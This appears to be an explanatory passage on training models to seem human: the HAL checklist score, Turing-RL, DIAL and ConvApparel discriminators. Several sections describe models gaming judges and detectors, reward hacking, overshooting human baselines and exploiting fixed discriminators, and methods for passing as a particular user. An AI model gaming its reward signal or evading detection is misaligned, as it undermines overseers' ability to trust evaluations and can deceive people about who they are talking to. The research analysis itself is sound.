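Uncertainty about the reply can then lead to bland text. Suppose 100 friends answer the driving-test message. Ten write "oh no", and the other 90 each write something different. A perfectly trained model would give "oh no" a probability of 10% and each of the others 1%. If the developer always picks the most probable reply, the model will write "oh no" every time, although 90% of the friends wrote something more specific. Drawing replies at random in proportion to their probabilities restores the variety, so the blandness comes partly from how developers generate text, not only from the loss. UserLM-8b's opening messages were about as varied in vocabulary as people's.

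Random draws can't supply missing knowledge, though. A model trained on the roundabout reply can learn that friends bring up shared history, but not what the history is, so it has to stay vague or make something up. *HumanLM* (2026) proposes training models to match users' underlying beliefs and emotions, arguing that existing simulators mostly copy the surface of users' language. The resulting models did well in the paper's own tests, but the only one released publicly came last of the 31 simulators in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because its developers had trained it to express opinions rather than to play customers.

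Suitable transcripts are also scarce. Gul and colleagues started with 3.2 million WildChat conversations, but only about 199,000 remained after they removed duplicates and conversations with a single user message. These transcripts show how people type to a machine, which differs from how they text a friend. Conversations that are more private might be better examples, but Gul and colleagues warn that a model trained on them could repeat personal information.

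The data researchers use often lacks some features of how people write. Gul and colleagues kept only the non-toxic part of WildChat, a sensible precaution that probably also removed some ordinary rudeness. DailyDialog has tidy capitalization and punctuation. In one conversation, a mother tells her child, "It's a rash. I'd better take you to see the doctor." A model can't learn from lines like this that people leave out capital letters and question marks.

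Even when the marks remain in the data, the loss gives them no special weight. Leaving out the question mark after "roundabout" affects one token, which counts as much as "the". If the loss also weights every token in the dataset equally, a pasted essay of 500 tokens counts 50 times as much as a ten-token text message. Habits that appear in almost every message, such as missing capitals, can still add up to a strong signal, which may be why UserLM-8b learned a convincing style. A well-timed joke is rarer, so a model can miss it with little effect on its average loss.

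### Why likelihood is hard to game

The main defence of SFT is that a model can't improve its score by writing something that pleases a judge. The loss depends on the probability the model assigns to words a person has already written, so padding a reply or adding a few typos doesn't lower it.

Likelihood also rewards a model for giving each kind of reply as often as people do. If 70% of friends commiserate about the driving test and 30% tease, a model that commiserates with probability *q* has an average log-probability of 0.7 log *q* + 0.3 log(1 − *q*). This is highest, at −0.61, when *q* is 0.7. It drops to −0.76 when *q* is 0.9 and falls without limit as *q* approaches 1. But if a judge gives commiseration 0.8 and teasing 0.7, the model maximises its reward by never teasing.

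A model can still lower its training loss by memorising examples, so researchers have to remove duplicates and measure likelihood on conversations it has not seen. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee good conversation, as the experiments with Meena and Blender showed. In one of Gandhi and colleagues' examples, someone whose cat has run away still hopes she will come back. The model trained by SFT asks, "Do you know where she went?", a question already answered in the previous turn.

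Gul and colleagues found that a reward can easily undo what SFT has taught. After SFT, 68% of their model's conversations passed as human. Reinforcement learning for the task alone cut this to 42%. The rate was 14% when the reward also included an LLM judge's rating of naturalness, and 25% when the judge compared each conversation with a real one. It recovered, to 72%, only when the researchers used a detector that they retrained every 25 steps to keep the simulator from learning a single way to fool it.

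Even then, the SFT version scored higher on two of the three detectors, with 25% against 9% on the strictest. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the simulator's ability to finish its task.

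## HAL: a score built from Turing-test transcripts and used as a training target

*HAL* (Human Aligning LLMs), released in January 2026 by Masum Hasan, Junjie Zhao and Ehsan Hoque of the University of Rochester, scores dialogues with a weighted checklist of 16 conversational habits, such as keeping replies short and making small typos. The researchers derived the habits and their weights from Turing-test transcripts, then used the score to decide which dialogues a model should learn to prefer. Anyone can read the checklist, whereas an AI-text detector, which served as the training reward for UserLM-2.0, gives developers a score without explaining it.

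### From 557 games to 16 statements

The transcripts came from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque dropped any game in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557 of 1,116. The original judges had picked out the human in 54.6% of those 557.

Those judges' explanations of their verdicts were patchy and often wrong. The researchers therefore had an LLM judge read both conversations from each game, decide which speaker was human, and write three to five general statements about what had made the human conversation human. Of the six models they tried, GPT-5 was right most often, in 64.8% of games, so they used its 2,735 statements.

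Many of these reasons were the same point in different words. Software grouped them by meaning into 53 clusters. An LLM then merged the overlapping clusters into 32 statements, which the researchers call HL32Q ("Human-Like 32 Questions").

This procedure is flawed because GPT-5 picked the wrong speaker in about 196 games, and the reasons it gave in those games for why "the human" sounded human describe the machine. Its 361 correct verdicts, with at most five reasons each, could have supplied only 1,805 of the 2,735 reasons the researchers kept. At least 930, about a third, must therefore describe a machine that GPT-5 mistook for the human.

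The next step partly corrects for this. An LLM judge read one conversation at a time and rated the speaker on each statement, from 1 (mostly absent) to 5 (conclusively present). The researchers used these ratings to fit a logistic regression, which finds the weight for each statement that best predicts whether the speaker was a person. If a statement actually describes machines, the regression can give it a negative weight.

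With GPT-5 as the rater, the weighted ratings classified 77.5% of conversations correctly in cross-validation, which tests on conversations held back from the fitting. A shorter version, HL16Q, uses only the 16 statements with the largest weights, positive or negative, and classified 77.1% correctly.

The weights clearly help, since GPT-5 was right only 65% of the time when it chose between two conversations itself, which should be easier than classifying one alone. The difference was larger for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, which chose the wrong speaker in 60% of games but whose ratings on the 32 statements classified 74% of conversations correctly. LLM judges can apparently rate the relevant habits reasonably well but combine those ratings badly. This fits the success of Zhang and colleagues' trained machine judges.

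### Calculating a score

The HL16Q score is a weighted sum:

score = (rating 1 × weight 1) + (rating 2 × weight 2) + … + (rating 16 × weight 16) − 2.662

A score of zero means that the formula considers a person and a machine equally likely. Each additional point multiplies the odds in favour of a person by about 2.7. These are the weights, with the statements shortened:

| Habit | Weight |
|---|---|
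| Brief, casual replies that don't over-explain | 1.37 |
| Small typos, uneven punctuation, informal grammar | 0.71 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | 0.34 |
| Building on the other person's message | 0.31 |
| Occasional impatience, ending the chat quickly | 0.26 |
| Admitting ignorance instead of inventing details | 0.12 |
| Staying on topic and steering the conversation | −0.18 |
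| Direct, concrete answers about oneself | −0.19 |
| Slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| Emojis, emoticons and playful elongations | −0.25 |
| Casual, playful humour | −0.31 |
| References to immediate context or recent activity | −0.36 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Niche cultural references that assume shared context | −0.50 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Suppose a judge compared the two replies to "failed my driving test again" and rated the friend's four points higher than the assistant's on each of brevity, loose punctuation and lower case. Those ratings would put the friend ahead by 4 × (1.37 + 0.71 + 0.47) = 10.2 points. If the judge also rated the friend's reply two points higher on each of the stretched "nooo", the assumption of shared context, the natural phrasing and the follow-up question, that lead would shrink by 2 × (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.73 + 0.43) = 3.8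 points. The friend would still be 6.4 points ahead, but mentioning the roundabout, which only someone who knew the sender would do, lowers the score.

### Why natural phrasing counts against being human

Nine of the 16 weights are negative, although all the statements began as descriptions of what makes people sound human. A conversation rated highest on every statement would score −0.54, which corresponds to a 37% chance that the speaker is a person.

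A negative weight lowers the predicted chance that a speaker is a person, because Hasan, Zhao and Hoque define the human class as 1 and the machine class as 0. Human conversations also score higher than machine ones on data not used to fit the regression, so the result doesn't come from swapped labels, which would have reversed every sign.

A regression weight measures what a habit adds once the other 15 are known, so the negative weight on natural phrasing does not mean that people phrase things less naturally than machines. Someone who writes short, lowercase messages with typos probably also phrases things naturally, so the weights on those habits already account for much of that naturalness, and the negative weight applies to the rest. If two speakers are equally brief and careless, the one with the more idiomatic English is more likely to be a machine, perhaps because language models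 rarely produce an awkward phrase.

Some of the other negative weights may come from the instructions the machines had received. Jones and Bergen (2025) reproduce the persona prompt given to GPT-4.5 and LLaMa in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. It includes instructions to use slang, show an interest in internet culture, use some dry humour and ask questions back. The habits in the table that correspond to these instructions (slang, humour, follow-up questions and niche references) all have negative weights. Judges' explanations are consistent with this in the case of questions, since those based on how a speaker handled questions, such as "Witness B always asks question back", were among the most accurate.

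However, the prompt can't explain all the weights. It also told the models to keep most replies under five words and to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, yet brevity and uneven punctuation have the largest positive weights. About half of the machines in the games didn't have the persona, and tidier or longer messages from them may have kept these weights positive.

The score therefore describes how, in early 2025, one group of students and online workers differed from a particular set of machines, some of which were playing a deliberately exaggerated teenager. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque caution that the weights are "not a universal measure of human-likeness".

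### Conversations about cancer

To see whether the score worked elsewhere, the researchers used transcripts from a medical-training trial. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*, had studied 51 health professionals and students who practised discussing advanced cancer. All 51 talked with standardized patients, people trained to play a patient for teaching. About half also practised with SOPHIE, a speaking avatar that plays a woman with lung cancer.

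Hasan, Zhao and Hoque scored 73 conversations with the human actors and 73 with SOPHIE. The actors averaged −1.66 and SOPHIE averaged −4.68, a gap of 3.02 points (95% interval 2.50 to 3.54). A randomly chosen actor conversation would score higher than a randomly chosen SOPHIE conversation 91% of the time.

This result is encouraging for a checklist derived largely from small talk between strangers, but the comparison was fairly easy. SOPHIE ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and Haut and colleagues report that users complained of robotic lines such as "Thank you for allowing me to express my emotions". Its turns were also longer than the actors', averaging 25 words against 20, and brevity has the largest weight in the formula. The 73 human conversations came from only 13 actors, so they are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

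The score ranked these conversations well, but its threshold was wrong for them. The actors' average score of −1.66 corresponds to a 16% chance of being human, so the formula would classify the average actor as a machine. Training needs only the ranking, but using the score as a detector would require resetting the threshold for each new kind of conversation.

Brevity alone could also close the gap. If the judge rated SOPHIE three points higher for brevity and changed no other rating, the score would rise by 3 × 1.3736 = 4.12, more than the whole difference between SOPHIE and the actors. SOPHIE would then average −0.56, well above the actors, even if it still briefly thanked the doctor for allowing it to express its emotions.

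### Turning the score into training pairs

To train models that would score higher, the researchers started with 500 short descriptions of fictional people and set aside 50 for testing. They expanded each of the other 450 into four related characters, 1,800 in total, and gave some an unpleasant trait such as hostility so that the characters would not all be agreeable. GPT-4.1 wrote each character a biography, a medical condition and a reason for seeing a doctor.

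Eight models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 405B, then wrote complete conversations between these patients and a doctor. GPT-5 scored the patient's side of each conversation. The researchers paired conversations about the same patient and kept the pairs whose scores differed by at least half a standard deviation, which gave 7,175 pairs. They labeled the higher-scoring conversation in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected".

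*HAL* reports 12,600 conversations, or seven per patient, but its breakdown by model adds up to 7,200, or four per patient. A poster about *HAL* also gives 7,200, but calls them pairs. The smaller number of conversations fits the pair count much better. If the scores followed a bell curve and didn't depend on the patient, the filter would keep about 72% of possible pairs. That would leave about 7,800 pairs with four conversations per patient, but more than 27,000 with seven.

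Language models wrote all the training conversations, so the trained models learned which machine-written patients to imitate. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the highest-scoring patients, averaging −2.69, and GPT-4.1 wrote the lowest-scoring, averaging −5.38. The trained models therefore probably learned, in part, to write more like Llama and less like GPT-4.1. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the smallest version scored highest and the largest scored lowest.

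The training method was DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*c*) / π₀(*c*) ) − log( π(*r*) / π₀(*r*) ) ] ),

where *c* is the chosen conversation and *r* the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a conversation, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.1 here, controls how strongly the method discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point.

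Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes a chosen conversation of 400 tokens about 2.5% more probable per token and leaves the rejected one unchanged, the first logarithm rises to about 10. Multiplying by β gives 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31. A small change in the probability of each token is therefore enough to separate two long conversations.

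Rafailov and colleagues explain that a pair has more influence on training when the model currently ranks it wrongly. But the loss doesn't depend on how far apart the two conversations' HL16Q scores were, so a conversation that won narrowly on brevity counts as much as one that won on everything.

Because the pairs were fixed in advance, the models also could not try out replies on the judge and learn which ones it wrongly favored, as they could have in reinforcement learning. They could still learn whatever bias the score had introduced into the pairs.

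### What changed in the trained models

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque trained seven Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters, and the final runs for all seven took only 48.5 hours of GPU time.

Every model's HL16Q score rose, but model size did not predict the gain. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen and the 1-billion-parameter Llama gained the most, and they had also started with the highest scores. All except the smallest Llama were still improving when training stopped. Most average scores were still below zero. Because the same score had been used to select the training pairs, the rise mainly confirms that DPO worked as intended. Human judges were needed to determine whether the models had become more human-like.

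Because the score is readable, the researchers could see which habits had changed. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, brevity changed most, as expected from its weight. The patients' ratings also became more alike for brevity, follow-up questions, staying on topic and giving direct answers about oneself. The last three all have negative weights, so the training probably reduced them, producing patients who rarely ask a question or volunteer a detail. Ratings for slang and references to recent activity became more spread out.

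This loss of variety is a problem if the aim is to resemble people in general, because some patients are terse and others talk at length about their families. A linear score can't allow for that range because it always rates shorter replies higher, just as SSA always rated more specific ones higher.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, work out what a reward would need to look like to avoid this. They treat human behaviour as a distribution, meaning how often people give each possible reply. Training on a reward leads exactly to that distribution only if, for every reply *y* to a prompt *x*,

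reward = β × log( *p*(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ) + *c*(*x*),

where *p* is the frequency of the reply among people, π₀ is its probability in the starting model and *c* can vary between prompts but not between replies. A reward of this kind is positive (apart from the constant) for replies the model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. Once the model matches people, the logarithm is zero for every reply and there is nothing left to gain.

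The HL16Q score comes closer to this form than most rewards do. A logistic regression fitted to equal numbers of human and machine conversations estimates, on a log scale, how much more common a set of ratings is among people than among machines. But the machines were those in Jones and Bergen's study, not the models being trained, and converting the scores into chosen and rejected pairs discards the size of the difference between them. The training includes no signal for when a model's replies are short enough.

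Yuan and colleagues also used DPO to train a model to prefer human replies over its own, but this made it only somewhat more human-like, and the benefit varied between domains. Fitting human replies directly, as in supervised fine-tuning, worked best in their tests and recovered more of the variety in how people answer the same question. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque left out supervised fine-tuning to isolate the effect of their score, so they didn't compare it with training on the score.

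They checked whether the training damaged the models' emotional intelligence. EmoBench consists of questions about understanding emotions and acting on that understanding, and EQ-Bench 3 grades longer responses to emotional situations. The EmoBench column below covers only the questions about acting on emotional understanding.

| Model | EQ-Bench 3, before | After | EmoBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
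| Llama 1B | 22.70 | 27.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3B | 33.65 | 46.75 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Llama 8B | 40.75 | 49.00 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 14B | 54.65 | 52.25 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 32B | 58.70 | 58.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 70B | 58.75 | 56.65 or 59.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 72B | 63.20 | 62.65 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The small models mostly improved, and the large ones barely changed. The paper's two tables give different EQ-Bench scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama after training, so it either lost about two points or gained about one.

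These results support the claim that the training left emotional intelligence largely intact, but not the abstract's broader claim that it left the models' "overall performance" unaffected, because Hasan, Zhao and Hoque report no tests of factual knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. The lack of an instruction-following test matters because Çalık and Akkus's friendly models got worse at following precise instructions.

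### What 326 comparisons can show

In the human evaluation, the researchers compared the 14-billion-parameter Qwen with its original version and with GPT-4o-mini. Participants chatted side by side with two of the three models, both playing the same patient, and then rated which was more human-like. If they were certain, the winner got 1 point and the loser none. If they thought their choice was only likely, the winner got 0.75 and the loser 0.25. A tie gave each model 0.5. A model's win rate is its average points per comparison.

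| Model | Comparisons | Win rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained with HAL | 227 | 61.8% | 1,557 |
| Qwen, original | 207 | 53.6% | 1,519 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34.3% | 1,424 |

Each comparison involved two models, so the total was 326 comparisons. The poster for *HAL* gives the trained model's 61.8% as the headline result, but this figure combines its results against the original Qwen with those against GPT-4o-mini, which people found much less human-like. Only the comparisons between the trained Qwen and the original measure the gain from training.

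The researchers don't report that result separately, but it can be estimated from the Elo ratings. Elo is a system from chess that adjusts each player's rating after every game, with a larger adjustment for a surprising result. The gap between two ratings implies an expected score. For the trained Qwen against the original, with a gap of 37.5 points, it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−37.5/400)) = 0.554.

Participants would therefore be expected to favour the trained model about 55% of the time. Against GPT-4o-mini, the same formula gives 68% for the trained Qwen and 63% for the original, so most of the trained model's lead over GPT-4o-mini predated the training.

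Even the 55% is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini took part in 218 of the 326 comparisons, so only 108 set the trained Qwen directly against the original. The other comparisons provide indirect evidence, because both versions of Qwen were compared with GPT-4o-mini. With these included, and if every judgment were a clear win or loss, the data would be consistent with a true rate between about 48% and 63%. The partial points narrow this range slightly, but each participant made up to five comparisons, which tends to widen it. The result leans towards an improvement but does not rule out no improvement.

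By the formula used earlier for the Turing test, the researchers would have needed nearly 700 direct comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%. They had less than a sixth of that number. Their evidence that the trained Qwen seems more human than GPT-4o-mini is much stronger.

The conversations were also brief. Participants had to exchange at least two turns with each chatbot, and the poster reports just over 1,500 messages across all 326 comparisons, or about five per comparison for both chatbots combined. Most participants evidently stopped soon after the minimum. They could notice short replies and typos immediately, but might need a longer conversation to find it odd that a patient never asks a question.

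Like Çalık and Akkus's online vote, this comparison included no human competitors, so its 62% win rate does not measure the same thing as LLaMa's 56% against people in the Turing test.

The model played a patient, not an assistant, in both training and evaluation. A patient can reasonably give short answers and leave the explaining to the doctor, but someone who asks an assistant how a mortgage works wants an explanation. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained this way could still be a good assistant, or whether it would seem more human in that role.

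### When the patient speaks

*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) used a HAL-trained model in a new version of SOPHIE, where clinicians and students talk aloud to an animated patient. Each of the 59 participants talked once with a patient run by the HAL-trained model and once with one run by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini seemed more natural and human-like to 32 participants (54%), while 13 (22%) chose the HAL-trained model and 14 noticed no difference.

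Of the 45 participants who had a preference, 71% chose GPT-4o-mini, whereas the Elo ratings from the text chats implied a 68% expected score for HAL. A split this uneven is unlikely to be chance. Slightly more participants started with GPT-4o-mini than with HAL (34 against 25), but that imbalance is too small to explain a reversal. More participants also said they would choose GPT-4o-mini for future practice (27 against 18), although their measured communication skills were the same with both.

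Hasan and colleagues conclude that the advantage in text did not carry over to speech. The weights may explain why. Two of the three largest positive weights are for typos and lowercase letters, which are inaudible. The other is for brevity, and a short answer that looks like texting on a screen may sound blank or uncooperative when an avatar says it to a doctor.

Speech also has cues that HL16Q misses. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared AI patients with human actors in transcripts about respiratory illness and found that the models used too few interjections, fillers and hesitations. No model was closest to the actors on every measure. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash best matched the length of the actors' replies, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to their rate of word repetition. The study didn't check these measures against people's impressions, so they may not all matter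 to a listener. But HAL's longer list of 32 statements had included hesitation, in a statement about hedging and imperfect recall. HAL's researchers dropped that statement when they cut the list to 16, because its weight in typed conversations was too small.

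## Turing-RL: rewarding a model for being mistaken for a particular person

The HL16Q score lists the habits that count as human before training begins. A developer can instead reward a model for fooling a judge, leaving the judge to notice whatever gives the model away. Wang and colleagues released a method of this kind, Turing-RL (RL stands for reinforcement learning), in June 2026. It trains a model to pass for one particular user, which is harder than passing for a person in general.

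### Training against a detector

The idea predates today's chatbots. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, trained two neural networks against each other. A generator wrote replies to lines from film and television subtitles. A discriminator read each exchange and estimated the probability that a person had written the reply, and that probability was the generator's reward. They updated the discriminator five times for each generator update, so a trick that fooled it was unlikely to work for long.

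Training with this reward alone broke down within hours. Whenever the generator produced poor replies for a while, the discriminator identified them all as machine-written and gave them low scores. These scores didn't indicate what a good reply would look like, and the generator had almost no chance of producing one at random. Li and colleagues fixed this by alternating the adversarial updates with ordinary training on real replies. Turing-RL also starts from a model already trained to imitate people through SFT.

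A single score for a whole reply also doesn't show which words lowered it. If the generator answers "what's your name" with "I don't know", a low score penalizes all three words equally, even though "I" could have begun a good reply such as "I am John". The researchers' better version therefore scored each partial reply by completing it five times and averaging the discriminator's scores.

They then measured how often each system fooled a separate evaluator, where 50% would be perfect. The adversarially trained generator reached only 10%, compared with 5% for an ordinary model that always picked the most probable next word. The same ordinary model reached 37% when it picked words at random in proportion to their probabilities, but many of those replies were nonsense. Asked how long someone had had "this falling sickness", it answered, "well everything you did was totally untrue." A high fooling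 rate can therefore result from an evaluator that misses incoherence rather than from convincing replies.

The adversarial model did better with human judges, who preferred its replies in 62% of comparisons with an earlier system and the earlier system's in 18%. But the judges were asked which reply was better, not which one sounded human.

### The reward and its cap

Turing-RL uses a large general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-397B, as the judge. The judge is given messages that a user wrote in earlier conversations, the conversation so far, and two candidates for the user's next message, in random order. One is the real message and the other was written by the model being trained. The judge assesses what each candidate responds to, what the user was probably trying to do, and whether the style and length fit. It then gives a score from 1 (strongest preference for the real message) to 7 (strongest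 preference for the model's), with 4 favouring neither.

It can be hard to tell which of two messages a real person wrote. In one example from the study's human evaluation, an assistant had just described protests and violence in Israel and the West Bank. One candidate for the user's next message was "if there is a war how long do you think it will be", and the other asked why the government was deploying more security forces if they weren't working. Both are plausible questions to ask next.

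For a score *s*, the reward is

reward = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6.

| Judge's score | Calculation | Reward | Reward without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − 1) / 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (4 − 1) / 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | (5 − 1) / 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A score of 7 means the judge is confident that the model's message is the user's, and therefore that the user's own message is the fake. Wang and colleagues don't want to give extra reward for this, because they consider a model that seems much "more human" than real people undesirable and a possible sign of reward hacking, which they had seen in early experiments. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in the Turing test raised the same problem.

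The cap matters because GRPO reinforces each reply according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. Suppose four replies score 3, 4, 5 and 7. With the cap, the last two both receive a reward of 0.67, which is 0.125 above the average, so training reinforces them equally. Without it, the 5 would be 0.04 above the average and the 7 would be 0.375 above, so training would reinforce the suspiciously perfect reply nine times as strongly as the convincing one.

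The cap weakens the incentive to overshoot but doesn't remove it, because a model still gains by moving from 4 to 5. The cap also rewards caution. Real people sometimes write things that look out of character. If an exact copy of a user therefore scored 2 half the time and 6 the other half, its average reward would be 0.42, less than the 0.50 for a model that always scored 4.

A separate penalty discourages messages that are much shorter or longer than the real one. In chat, the model loses nothing if its message is between 60% and 140% of the real length. At 30%, it loses 0.20, slightly more than the value of one point on the judge's scale. Unlike HL16Q, this penalty pushes the model towards the user's actual message length.

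### Training an 8-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using human messages from 1,288 users' chats with AI assistants in PRISM and from 1,282 users across 14 Reddit forums. The model received a few of each user's earlier conversations and a short persona that another model had written from them. It wrote brief reasoning before each message, and GRPO compared four attempts at a time.

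They trained other copies from the same SFT starting point with different rewards, including one for matching the content of the user's real message. Training on a judge's similarity score had ruined Gandhi and colleagues' models, but it didn't ruin these, perhaps because the judge was far larger.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, then judged the messages on the same seven-point scale. Turing-RL scored highest in both settings, by a wide margin in chat. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which the researchers only prompted, did barely better than the untrained Qwen3-8B. Their messages were wordy and hedged, like an assistant's.

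Qwen3.5-397B was also the judge during training. A much smaller model trained on its verdicts learned to write convincing messages, which Qwen3.5-397B didn't do itself when prompted. Evidently, it can recognise what a user might say more easily than it can write it, and training on a judge's verdicts relies on that difference.

### What human judges made of it

For the human evaluation, 360 people recruited through Prolific read users' earlier messages and chose which of two candidate messages each user had written. Each percentage in the table shows how often people picked the model's message, based on 600 choices about 100 users. The margins are 95% intervals, in percentage points.

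| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49% ± 6.1 | 41% ± 4.5 |
| SFT, then similarity reward | 50% ± 5.5 | 52% ± 4.9 |
| SFT, then Turing reward | 57% ± 5.0 | 50% ± 5.1 |

The Turing reward clearly helped on Reddit, where people could spot the SFT model's comments more often than chance but not Turing-RL's (*p* = 0.0095 for the difference between the two models). The similarity reward worked just as well there. In chat, Turing-RL beat both SFT (*p* = 0.044) and the similarity reward (*p* = 0.022), but this evidence is weaker because the researchers made four such comparisons. Only the Reddit improvement over SFT would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests (Holm's).

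The chat result is also a problem for a method that aims at indistinguishability. The SFT model was already at 49%, almost exactly chance. Turing-RL's interval runs from 52% to 62%, so people picked its messages over the real ones more often than chance would explain, a mild case of the overshoot that the cap was meant to prevent.

Perhaps the SFT model was at 49% only because people were poor judges. They had to read about 1,300 words for each chat question, and Sonnet was at least as accurate in most conditions. If they were poor judges, the Turing reward may have fixed real flaws that they missed. But Sonnet and the training judge are both LLMs and may share blind spots, so their agreement doesn't show whether it did.

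Wang and colleagues say that the human study validates broad trends but is not conclusive, especially for Reddit. People found the Reddit questions harder and spent an average of 73 seconds on each judgment, compared with 51 for chat.

### A particular person, or just a person?

The judge always compares the model's message with a real one, so it could often decide by picking the message that sounds less like a chatbot, without using any information about the user. One of the researchers' tests gives some reason to suspect this, because a version of the model that received only the persona, and none of the user's earlier messages, got about the same Turing scores from Sonnet as the full version.

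The persona does describe the user's verbal quirks, usual message length and background, so the model had some information about the person it was imitating. A stricter test would compare its message with a real message from a different user. If judges found the stranger's message equally convincing, they would be measuring how human a message sounds, not whether it sounds like this user.

The model's messages also rarely matched what the user actually said. Content overlap, scored from 0% to 100%, averaged about 5% in chat and 3% on Reddit for one version. The researchers want messages the user could have written, so low overlap isn't a failure by their standard. The similarity reward produced no more overlap than the Turing reward did. A simulator like this could be useful for testing an assistant on varied, realistic messages, but it would be a poor way to find out what a particular person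 thinks.

### DIAL: a new discriminator for every round

The judge in Turing-RL doesn't change during training, so a flaw it misses at the start is never penalized. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to exploit this. *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) returns to the older approach of retraining the detector. Its method, DIAL, trains a simulated user for testing Ash, a mental-health chatbot.

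They began with SFT, training Llama 3.3 70B on up to 160,000 sessions with real users. They then trained a smaller model as a discriminator, which estimates after every user message the probability *p* that the user is real. The reward for a message is the change it causes in the log-odds:

reward = log( *p*(after) / (1 − *p*(after)) ) − log( *p*(before) / (1 − *p*(before)) ).

If a message cuts the probability from 80% to 50%, its reward is log 1 − log 4, or −1.39. The formula therefore penalizes the specific message that gave the simulator away. It also provides a useful signal when the discriminator is nearly certain, which is when training failed for the 2017 generator. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is only 0.9 percentage points, but it adds 2.3 in log-odds.

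The researchers had the simulator write eight alternatives to each of the messages with the highest and lowest rewards. They paired good alternatives with bad ones for DPO, then trained a new discriminator on the updated simulator's sessions. They did this three times.

Zhu and colleagues chose DPO over continuous reinforcement learning because a simulator would eventually exploit a fixed discriminator, and retraining the discriminator throughout would take a lot of compute. They say that working in separate rounds "naturally prevents reward hacking". That claim is too strong, because each set of pairs reflects the quirks of the discriminator that ranked it, and only the next discriminator can detect their effect on the simulator. Some vocabulary measures did swing back and forth between rounds.

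The training did restore variety that SFT had suppressed. In real users' sessions, 86% of word pairs were distinct. The share was 73% after SFT and 84% after three rounds of DIAL.

Four annotators also compared real and simulated sessions side by side and learned the right answer after each pair, a kind of practice Jones and Bergen had suggested for Turing-test judges. The annotators identified the real session 67% of the time after SFT and 55% after the third round. With 100 judgments per version, the 12-point drop could be chance, but all four annotators did worse with the final simulator.

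The discriminators remained harder to fool. They were right about the later versions of the simulator only 53% or 54% of the time after one message, but nearly 90% of the time by the 25th turn. Many of the giveaways, such as repeated phrases and odd changes of topic, appear only over a whole conversation. Turing-RL's judges assessed one new message at a time, so its results give little indication of how long the model could keep up the imitation.

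### How much a trained discriminator can detect

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminator to measure human-likeness but doesn't train anything against it. The team, at Google, collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. They had three simulators play the shopper. One worked from a prompt alone, one was also given three similar real conversations, and one was trained on the human data with SFT. A conversation's human-likeness score is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the shopper was a person.

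The LLM used as a discriminator was right 57% of the time before any training for the task and 99% of the time after fine-tuning on real and simulated conversations. Even a simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached 92%. The fine-tuned discriminator gave the simulators an average score of 0.004 out of 1.

This is a reason for caution about Turing-RL, because a trained judge may easily detect text that fools an untrained one. The comparison is imperfect, since Turing-RL's judge could see the user's history and compare the model's message with the real one, which made its task easier than the untrained discriminator's. But Turing-RL's results don't show how the model would do against a discriminator trained on the model's messages.

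The score also depends heavily on which simulators the discriminator was trained on. Meshi and colleagues trained one version on the prompted simulator alone, and it gave the SFT simulator's conversations a nearly perfect average of 0.96. A version trained on the SFT simulator gave that simulator's conversations zero. A discriminator's human-likeness score therefore means little for a simulator it wasn't trained to detect.

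A simulator that scores near zero can still be useful. When the researchers replaced the helpful shopping assistant with a deliberately bad one, the SFT simulator showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers did, even though it had trained only on conversations with the helpful one.

### Can the same signal teach capability?

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (October 2026) builds on Turing-RL and tests whether learning to fool a judge is a purely cosmetic skill. It trains a small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead of a person. The student answers a question, and the stronger model, acting as teacher, estimates the probability that it wrote the answer itself. The logarithm of that probability is the student's reward. The teacher never provides its own answer or labels the student's as correct or incorrect.

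The student still became more accurate in all four subjects. The last column shows the result of rewarding it for correct answers instead, with a program checking them.

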